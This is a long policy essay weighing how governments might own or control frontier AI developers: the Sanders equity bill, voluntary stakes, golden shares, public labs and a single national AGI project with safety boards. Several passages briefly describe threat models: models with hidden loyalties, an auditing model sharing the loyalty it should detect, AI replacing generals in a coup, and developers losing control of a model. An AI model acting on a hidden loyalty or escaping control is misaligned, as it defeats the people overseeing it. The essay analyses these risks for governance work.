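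AI also differs from oil in that it does not run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reaches the conclusion in its title by examining countries before and after their oil dwindled. A state that depended on AI revenue could not expect the same shift toward democracy. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse because it already had strong institutions. The United States would also start as an established democracy. Its voters could still demand schools that bring the treasury no profit, so the outcome would depend on whether elections still constrained the government after citizens lost their economic power.

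Private ownership would not prevent the curse either, because the state could live on taxes from AI companies. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% in OECD countries in 2022. By comparison, oil provides about 30% of Norway's public revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI replaced most paid work, wages would no longer give ordinary people a share of what the economy produced. That would be a strong reason to give the public a claim on AI profits, though not to let ministers control the money.

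### One Western project or several

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He thought a joint venture was more likely than formal nationalization, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and working with the Pentagon as Boeing does.

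Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups could not keep Chinese spies out or slow down for safety while they competed with one another. He also thought it reckless to let private chief executives command what might become the world's most powerful weapon, because they might be able to overthrow the government. He trusted public command because courts, laws and "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" had restrained the American state for centuries. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies the weakness in this argument. If the project succeeded, AI might replace the generals and so remove the safeguard he relied on.

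At the end of 2026 no national AGI project exists, though Aschenbrenner's dates for one have not yet passed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The study also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, but warns that existing checks and balances were not designed for a national project. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

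Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the choice more evenly. A single project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It would also reduce the number of developers that could make a disastrous mistake. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. A merged project would be safer unless its own risk was higher than that. But developers share methods and blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Chinese developers would also continue either way.

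Merging AI developers could also intensify the race with China. One project with all the West's computing power might move faster and gain a lead, which it could later use to work on safety. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project too. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

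A single project has fewer systems to secure and better access to the government's security experts. But it is also a more attractive target, and a very large project might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was a secret, centralized national effort. Forethought suggests that the government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

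The main argument for having several projects instead of one is that it distributes power. Competitors have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models widely, whereas a monopoly could keep its best ones for itself and the government. A single project could promise broad access and outside audits, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks. But such promises would be matters of policy, which leaders with enough power could abandon.

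Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It stresses its uncertainty, and thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, and Forethought puts the chance of a resulting catastrophe below 10%. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely, and believed that a single project would slow down, might reasonably accept more concentrated power. Barnett and Scher think it is more likely, but they still reject a US national project because they expect it to race. The discussion has since extended to projects shared between countries, the subject of Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

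Much of this debate is about how many AI projects there are rather than who owns them. The arguments against having a single project therefore apply much less to buying one company than to nationalizing the whole industry.

### How long a monopoly would last

Norway could control its oil because nobody could drill in its waters without permission. In 1946 the United States could monopolize fissionable material at home because making it required enormous plants. By contrast, a trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and developers abroad can build their own models. The best openly available models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading American ones by months.

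Better algorithms also shrink a lead. Suppose a state reserves for itself every model that needs at least 100 units of computing power to train, and better methods cut the power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A rival could match a 100-unit model with about 33 units after one year, 11 after two and fewer than 4 after three. To keep that ability to itself, the state would have to keep lowering its limit until it was policing fairly ordinary data centres. Advanced chips are harder to copy than models, so a government might slow rivals more effectively by controlling chips, which it can do without owning a developer.

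Nationalizing American AI developers would not give the US government control of Chinese ones. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that US government evaluators have published assessments of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Nationalization would be only a small part of a US project to gain worldwide control, like the one Barnett and Scher describe. The project would also have to stay ahead, stop dangerous abilities from spreading to terrorists and turn its lead into a decisive advantage, all without starting a war.

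Researchers can also spread a project's methods, because they carry them in their heads. A state could restrict their movements, as several Chinese companies already do. Aschenbrenner expected an American project to involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Such rules might protect secrets, but they would put off some of the best recruits, and researchers who cannot quit lose an important way to protest. If AI takes over most of the research, the state will depend less on researchers and keep its monopoly more easily.

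If the technology leaks to others, no one can abuse a monopoly on it for as long, but leaks also undermine the main security argument for nationalization, which is to keep dangerous abilities in a few trusted hands. Even a short lead could allow lasting harm. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that self-improving AI could give the leading project an overwhelming advantage, though it thinks outside oversight and compulsory sharing could prevent this.

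### Judging new models in secret

Public inquiries into state enterprises have often come years late, as they did for Equinor and Eskom. Even the Aberfan tribunal, which worked quickly, took ten months. Its findings were still useful because coal tips had hardly changed in the meantime. An AI developer may replace its main model more than once in ten months, so an inquiry could accurately describe a system that nobody uses any more.

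Overseers would therefore need to see models before release and judge them within weeks. Ownership could help because the state would have a right to the training records instead of having to negotiate for access. But classification would reduce the number of people who could check the results. Access alone would also not make overseers critical, as the history of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows. AI might help by searching records too long for any human to read, but an auditing model from the developer under investigation might have the same hidden loyalty it was supposed to find.

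Secrecy is already a problem under arrangements looser than nationalization. The Wilson Center found that the public record does not yet show how agencies use the evaluators' findings. Private developers also disclose little, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls public disclosure about the science and common practices of AI development "minimal". But Congress can require a company to publish its safety tests. An employee who reveals them usually risks a lawsuit or a lost job, whereas revealing classified tests risks prison. So AI strengthens the case for giving public inspectors full access and weakens the case for putting a developer under the security services.

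### Whether private owners pose the same dangers

Supporters of nationalization can rightly reply that all these dangers already exist under private ownership. A founder could plant a hidden loyalty in a model, an AI company could keep its best model to itself, and its owners could grow rich without needing many workers. A president could also replace officials with AI systems bought from a private company. Preventing that requires laws on how the government uses AI, whoever makes it.

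The reply is less convincing about the combination of powers. A company leader who planned a coup would first have to get his models into an army he did not command, and government buyers could compare them with a competitor's. The head of a government that owned the only developer would already command the army, choose the buyers and decide what to classify. He could also try to direct the prosecutors who would investigate him. A company has no comparable power to tax, arrest or conscript people.

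This advantage of private ownership depends on having several capable developers and a government willing to enforce the law against them. If one company pulled far ahead, or if officials became too dependent on it to challenge it, its unelected leaders would have much of a monopoly's power. Breaking up the company or forcing it to share its models would address that danger more directly than nationalizing it, but a state that waited too long might be unable to do either.

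## Government shares in AI companies

A government can also hold shares in AI companies without merging or running them. American proposals range from a gift of a few per cent of the stock to the 50 per cent that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. How much control a stake would bring depends on its size, its voting rights and who casts the votes.

### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders published the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. He calls it a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in stock instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so existing investors would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever a company later issued more stock, even to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal amount.

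The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. It would cover far more than frontier developers. Nvidia, for example, would owe half its stock because it makes AI chips.

Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI work. Google would have to split DeepMind and its AI data centres from its search engine, and Microsoft's software business could no longer own shares in OpenAI. Read literally, the clause would also stop asset managers from holding AI stock, which Sanders presumably does not intend. The deadline is very short. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

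The bill also bars an AI company from sharing directors with any organization that is not an AI company. This would probably force OpenAI's foundation and its business, whose boards overlap, to stop sharing directors.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. It would vote the shares, put as many directors on each board as those shares allowed, and publish its votes every quarter. The directors it chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. But the bill does not rank the goals, so it would allow one director to delay a model for public safety and another to rush it out to keep the company solvent.

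### Smaller, voluntary stakes

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Lichtenberg reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already raised the idea of a government stake with officials in private. According to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*, Altman and President Trump discussed a plan for AI companies to give up shares voluntarily and for the public to receive the dividends. Industry sources quoted in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) expected gifts of 1 to 5%. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Altman wanted each leading company to give 5%.

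Trump was enthusiastic but vague. On June 10 he said the plan would make the public "very rich", but the executives he intended to meet had reportedly not yet received invitations (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). In early July a person familiar with OpenAI's offer described the talks as very preliminary, and in late September Trump still said only that he "might" take shares.

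The Sanders bill had not become law by December either. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves its chances, but Trump could veto it. In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders promoted a different bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce that bill in January.

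Sanders claims in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that leading AI companies have endorsed his idea. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public funds with stakes in AI, but neither proposed giving those funds half its stock.

### What the public would receive

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion. That is roughly $1,010 for each of about 345 million residents.

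If valuations halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and the payment would fall to about $510. The drop would be quick because the bill bases the payment on the fund's average value over a single year. If prices halved midway through a year, that year's payment would be about $760 and the next year's about $510. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, have had similar swings, falling from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the bill's findings.

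Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would still have lost $3.5 trillion in assets, and people who had come to rely on the payments would feel the loss. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

The fund would also have trouble finding the cash. Many of its shares would be in companies that pay little or nothing in dividends, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares, though the commission could choose to. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years. It could instead press the companies to pay dividends, which would leave them less to spend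 on new models and safety. The public could not have both the full payment and lasting control unless the companies became very profitable.

A 5% stake would bring in much less. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, a fund with the same payout rule would pay each resident about $100 a year. If Anthropic alone gave 5%, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each resident would get about $11 a year.

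### What half the shares would control

The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes a similar tax proposed by two law professors. The law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend said the tax would not give the government a controlling stake. With a 50% stake, that is true only if all the other shareholders vote together, which rarely happens. If the holders of a fifth of the other shares didn't vote, the state would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

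Special shares complicate this. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The bill would require companies to issue new shares in every class, regardless of their charters, so the state might receive a second founders' share. The bill does not specify how many votes that share would carry, and the two shares could not both carry 50.1%.

| Share of the vote on most matters | Now | If only the ordinary votes are split with the state | If the founders' votes are split too |
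|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company | 50.1% | 50.1% | 25.05% |
| The state | 0 | 24.95% | 50% |
| Other shareholders | 49.9% | 24.95% | 24.95% |

In the first case, the founders could outvote the state on everything. In the second, nobody could pass anything over the state's objection.

The state's control of the board would be just as uncertain. Anthropic's trust holds a share that lets it fill four of the seven seats. If the state received a copy of that share, the state and the trust might each be unable to fill those seats alone. If the state had no say in filling them, it could at best compete for the other three. The OpenAI foundation's special stock would raise the same question.

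Sanders has promised the public "equal representation on each company's board", but his bill provides only as many directors as the fund's shares can elect. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that gives the fund half the votes on every matter. Without that sentence, the founders who had protected their control most carefully would have the best chance of defending it in court.

### Who chooses and dismisses the commissioners

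The president would nominate the commissioners from congressional lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. Sanders's office describes the candidates as bipartisan, but the majority party in each chamber would write that chamber's lists. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name.

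If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it could give itself four seats and fill the rest with friendly independents. The members' five-year terms would not be staggered, so one Congress could choose the whole commission. Under divided government, the president might refuse to nominate anyone. The bill gives the president 30 days to act but sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

Under Sanders's bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words in a 1914 law protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Eleven days after Sanders published the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the FTC protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners without alleging any of these faults.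 The majority held that the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise his executive power.

Supporters of the fund could argue that its commission would differ from the trade commission because it would vote shares. The Court relied on the trade commission's power to make rules, decide cases and sue companies. It also left open whether Congress can protect the members of bodies that exercise no executive power from removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, stay in office while her case continued. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the five justices in the majority did not consider the Federal Reserve's work executive.

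That argument would probably fail. The commission would be part of the Treasury, and it would pursue goals set by Congress using shares taken by law from private companies. The Court justified its treatment of the Federal Reserve by the long history of American central banking, and an AI fund has no such history. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, read *Slaughter* as covering every agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

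Courts usually strike down only the invalid removal clause and leave the rest of a law in force. The commission would keep its shares and board seats, but the president could dismiss its members at any time. Replacements would still have to come from a list and win Senate approval, which would slow a president who wanted to appoint loyalists. The president could also leave seats empty, and the Sanders bill does not say how many members the commission needs to make a decision. Through the commission's seven members, a president could put pressure on the boards of a whole industry, whereas at Eskom a minister could replace the board of one company.

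Chief Justice John Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that presidential control makes government accountable, because voters who dislike a decision know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". This is an advantage over control by a little-known commission. But voters can dismiss a president only once every four years, and he cannot run for a third term.

The ruling also affects licensing, the main alternative to state ownership. A federal agency that licensed AI models would clearly exercise executive power, so Congress could no longer protect its heads from dismissal. Congress could still assign decisions to courts or require the agency to publish its test results.

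The bill is stronger on ordinary conflicts of interest. Commissioners could not own AI stock or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and they could not work for one for five years afterwards. But these limits do not cover the directors whom the commissioners appoint, who would see far more of the companies. The bill also contains a drafting error. It requires the commission to publish a yearly report on the conduct of commissioners who sit on company boards, but another clause forbids commissioners to sit on them, so the report would cover nobody if the bill were taken literally.

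### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them. In a post quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, he notes that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) similarly points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the administration a financial interest in whether to limit the release of one of the company's models.

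OpenAI presents its offer as a way to share the gains from AI, but Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation.

Supporters can reply that the government already profits from every successful company through taxes. If an AI company earns $10 billion and pays the full federal rate of 21%, the Treasury receives $2.1 billion. Owning 5% of the company would raise the government's total claim on the profit to about $2.5 billion, and owning half would raise it to about $6 billion. The reply is therefore strong for a 5% stake, which would hardly change the government's financial interest, but weak for the Sanders bill, which would nearly triple it.

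The conflict would be worst for rules that affect the whole industry. If officials delayed one model and a company worth $1.5 trillion lost a tenth of its value, the payment to each resident would fall by about $11, and few voters would care. If a general pause cut the value of every company in the fund by a tenth, each resident would lose about $100 a year, and a family of four would lose $400. Sanders wants such a pause, so his fund bill would give voters a financial reason to oppose his pause bill.

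Shared ownership could also make a pause easier. Private developers race partly because each fears losing customers to the others. A public fund that owned half of each developer would lose much less when one overtook another, and the public would also be harmed by an accident. The fund could vote for the same delay at every company.

The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. The clause is meant to prevent a cartel, but a court might decide that it also prevents a joint delay for safety reasons. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* raises the opposite concern, that directors with identical goals will vote alike anyway and nobody will be able to enforce the ban. Congress could add an exception for safety decisions, though companies might then present price-fixing as a safety decision.

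### What happened at Intel

The US government's stake in Intel shows how a small holding works. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from grants and a defence programme that Congress had already funded. Under the terms set out in Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), the government got no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

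The US government's stake in Intel has been an excellent investment so far. By April 2026 the shares were worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Much of the money would otherwise have gone to Intel as grants, with no shares in return. But the government bought below the market price and shortly before Intel's sales recovered, so the profit is weak evidence that officials are good at choosing investments.

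The government has almost no formal say in how Intel is run. But in August 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, before announcing a $15 billion sale of new stock. Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Executives often consult large investors this way, and Lutnick does not seem to have changed the plan. But before the government bought its shares, Trump had demanded Tan's removal, so Tan had an unusually strong reason to keep officials happy. British ministers influenced nationalized industries through similar private contacts.

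One term of the deal gives the government more leverage than its votes do. If Intel's stake in its chip factories falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. The shares were worth about $83 in April, so selling control of the factories would cost Intel's other shareholders a lot of money.

The Cato Institute counts about 20 companies, including Intel, in which the Trump administration holds shares or similar rights. DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists to hold these stakes and that an executive order cannot create one.

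### Norway's oil fund

Sanders also cites Norway's oil fund, now worth more than $2 trillion, but it is a very different kind of owner. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares through small stakes in thousands of companies, and it may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. It invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of the businesses the fund partly owns.

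Parliament created the fund by law and decides how much the government may spend from it. The finance ministry sets the investment rules, and a branch of the central bank chooses the shares. Under a long-standing guideline, governments should spend only the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year, though they can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The American fund would depend on a single industry and pay out 5% of its value.

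The fund publishes its votes five days before each shareholders' meeting and gives reasons when it opposes a company's board, but its votes rarely decide the result. For example, it voted against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, and shareholders approved the pay both times.

Even this fund has struggled to keep financial interests from influencing its ethical rules. It used to sell its shares in companies that breached those rules. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. He had a reasonable aim, which was to keep the fund broadly invested. But Norway, with no AI industry to protect, still relaxed its standards partly because technology shares had become too important to give up. An American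 fund that owned half of its country's AI industry would face much stronger pressure to do the same.

DeHaven also objects to the comparison because Norway and Alaska saved money from oil that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. Sanders replies that AI companies never paid the people whose work they used. If he is right, the public deserves part of the profit, but it does not follow that a commission in Washington should vote the shares.

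### The designs on the three tests

| Design | Accountability | Priority for safety | Dispersion of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Published votes, but voters could blame Congress, the president or the commission | Could block a dangerous release at some companies, but delays would cost the public money | Weakens founders, but may give one president influence over every developer |
| Voluntary 5% gift | Depends on who holds and votes the shares | Too small to stop a release | Changes little, unless donors receive favours |
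| Stake on Intel's terms | Poor, because officials and executives talk in private | No vote to use against the board on most matters | Adds to the president's informal influence |
| Fund on Norway's model | Good: parliament sets the rules and the fund publishes its votes | Very little influence over any one company | Leaves control with other shareholders |

Only the Sanders bill would give the public real power over what AI companies release, but that power would be dangerous if the president could dismiss the commissioners. The smaller designs avoid most of that danger but would do almost nothing to make AI safer.

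Congress could separate the two aims by taking shares that pay dividends but carry no votes. A president could not then appoint directors through the fund, and founders would keep their present control. The public would receive dividends, but it would still need laws and inspectors to stop a dangerous model, and stopping one would still reduce those dividends.

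## Public laboratories, veto shares and joint projects

Non-voting shares would pay the public dividends but leave every decision about a dangerous model to the company. A public laboratory, a golden share, a single national project or a partnership with allied countries would each give the state a say in what a developer builds or releases. Strict regulation could also let the state stop a release without changing who owns the company.

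### A new public laboratory

Switzerland has a public AI laboratory working alongside private companies. In September 2025, its two federal universities of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone may download, inspect and change. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the centre contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time. The ETH Board, whose members the Swiss government appoints to supervise the federal universities, provided funding. The universities and the centre decide when to release a model.

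Apertus is small and cheap by the industry's standards. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that training the larger version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million processor hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to $12 million to $18 million, before salaries and failed experiments. OpenAI used about three times as many operations for GPT-4, released in 2023, based on the figure in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The federal universities and institutes have put 20 million francs into the wider programme, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, whereas Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases.

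The model's performance reflects its budget. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, says the first version was around two years behind the best American models when it came out. In the developers' own tests, it did much worse than open models of similar size at programming, mathematics and reasoning. An improved version followed in July 2026, but Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found that it was still worse than commercial models at keeping its answers to what the sources supported. Part of the gap comes from the developers' decision not to train on websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

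Apertus has still found users. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that journalists in Basel use it to compare politicians' old statements with what they did later. The article also quotes one of the project's leaders, who says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Outsiders can audit Apertus without permission because its developers published their code, data recipes and intermediate versions of the model. Chernobyl's operators, by contrast, did not know about faults that the reactor's designers had discussed for years. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and nobody can recall those copies, but that matters little for a model of its ability. A public laboratory whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to keep it closed, which would make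 it harder for outsiders to audit.

A new laboratory also leaves private developers in place, so it does not concentrate power, but it cannot stop them from releasing models. It would probably be most useful as a source of officials who have trained large models themselves, as Norway had officials who understood oil. Inspectors who had only worked on models two years behind the frontier would still miss things, and catching up would be expensive. Current AI, an organization founded at the 2025 Paris AI summit, is mobilizing $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Belfield expected in 2024 that a single frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade.

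### Turning failed companies into national laboratories

Schneier and Sanders would get a frontier laboratory more cheaply by waiting for investors to abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, then taking the companies over. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so this may not be possible for a long time.

They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become a government agency supervised by Congress, similar to a national laboratory. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners, nationwide service and strict rules on charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay. The laboratories would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data and try to make AI useful rather than replace people.

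A failed company might be cheap to buy, but it would be expensive to run, because investors would have given up on it for losing money and the public would take on its losses. Politicians would also be tempted to keep the utilities' prices too low, as British ministers did with electricity to please voters. Low prices and unpaid municipal bills did more than corruption to put Eskom in debt. An AI utility with the same troubles would need constant rescues, another case of the soft budget constraint.

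The pay rule is a mistake if the aim is safety. The Atomic Energy Commission hired universities and companies to run its laboratories partly to keep its scientists off civil service pay. Schneier and Sanders say that dissatisfied employees can go elsewhere. Many would, leaving fewer people able to spot a misleading test result.

The president would normally appoint the head of such an agency and could dismiss him. Congress could hold hearings and cut the budget, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had those powers and became an advocate for the atomic programme. Separating the computers from the laboratory could be a better safeguard, because a laboratory director who wanted to run a dangerous model would need machines that belonged to somebody else. Utilities usually have to serve every customer, though, so if the computers were run as a utility, Congress would have to give the computers'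 owners a right to refuse.

### A golden share

In June 2025 the US government received a golden share in U.S. Steel in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share cost the government nothing and pays no dividend. Without the president's consent, U.S. Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, reduce its promised investments, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The president can also appoint one independent director. The company's charter gives these rights to Donald Trump by name while he is in office, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments after that.

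The government first used the share about three months later. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its works in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers there. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned U.S. Steel that the president would block the plan, and the company dropped it. The government got its way with a private warning, as British ministers usually had, so it never had to justify a formal veto.

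These rights protect jobs, investment and the company's famous name, but none of them concerns safety. In August 2025 an explosion at the company's Clairton plant near Pittsburgh killed two workers. Nothing suggests that the golden share contributed to the accident. But a government that can keep a plant open to protect jobs, and has no matching duty to keep it safe, could easily make such accidents more likely.

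A golden share in an AI developer would need to give the government a veto over a different list of decisions. These might include releasing a model, transferring model files abroad and weakening the company's safety committee in any way. The share would also need to carry a right of inspection, because otherwise the government could block only what the company disclosed. Equinor's managers, for example, chose to tell Norway's oil ministry very little about the company's troubles in the United States.

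Governments can also give up a golden share. Britain kept one in Jaguar when it privatized the carmaker in 1984, then waived it in 1989 so that Ford could buy the company. An American president might waive a veto over model releases just as readily if a rival country had a better model.

One advantage of this design over ownership is that the government can veto a release but cannot order one. Private shareholders would still choose most of the managers, so a minister could not replace a whole board as Lynne Brown did at Eskom. But a president who wanted a model released could still refuse consent for something else the company needed, such as a merger, until it cooperated.

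### One national project with built-in safeguards

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* covers ways to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether Washington should bring all frontier development under its direct control. The government might not have to buy the companies, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows that is disputed. Belfield estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars.

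A civilian board of technical experts would control the main decisions. It would be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints that board's five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. It can only make recommendations about nuclear weapons plants, whereas the AI board would have authority from Congress to forbid actions.

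Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a model, after the main training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it new powers or access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. If the staff could not make the case, the project would have to wait. Long pauses are likely, according to the study, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for far more advanced models.

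Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. To keep it halted, they would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour and then get approval from more senior people, with the board making the final decision. An employee who disagreed with a decision could argue the case anonymously, through a representative, before a panel of outsiders. The project would also have its own inspector general and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

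These rules address several failures in nuclear history. Warnings about Chernobyl's control rods were never added to the operators' instructions, and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep worrying results from its cooling tests from reaching Congress. Both failures would have been less likely if the engineers had been required to report their results to a board and an auditor at the same time.

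The rules are much weaker against a president. The study appeared nine months before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. A board that can forbid federal employees to train a model almost certainly exercises executive power, so after that decision the president could dismiss its members at will. Inspectors general are also vulnerable. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

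Requiring a fixed number of votes, even when seats are empty, would help prevent a president from forcing an approval by dismissing board members. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to approve a model, and two members object. If the law always requires four votes, dismissing the two objectors leaves three members, who can't approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. But if the law requires only four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve the model immediately.

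The study treats the concentration of power as beyond its scope, although it advises the project to plan for an attempted coup by insiders. This is a large omission, because the concentration of power is the main argument against a single project. The board would have authority only over technical safety, and others would decide on the strategic use of models. The study concedes that the two overlap, and a president could exploit this by calling a disputed deployment a strategic decision.

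### A partnership with allies

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes sharing the project with other democracies. The United States, European allies, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia would join companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in paying for very large computing clusters. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security services. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive limited access, though it is also notorious for delays and overruns. He expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the main reason to share.

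The partnership would begin with one pilot model and, if that went well, gradually absorb the private developers. They would not be banned from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Belfield admits that this would be "an additional concentration: from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He defends it by arguing that rising costs are already forcing out everyone except a few giant companies. But several American developers were still competing at the end of 2026, and a monopoly on chips would end that competition much faster than costs have.

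Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and his design undermines his reason for the one on misuse. He argues that a project with several decision-makers is harder to abuse, but he expects the US government to make the decisions while allies are only informed or consulted. He thinks Washington would reject joint voting because it might produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted.

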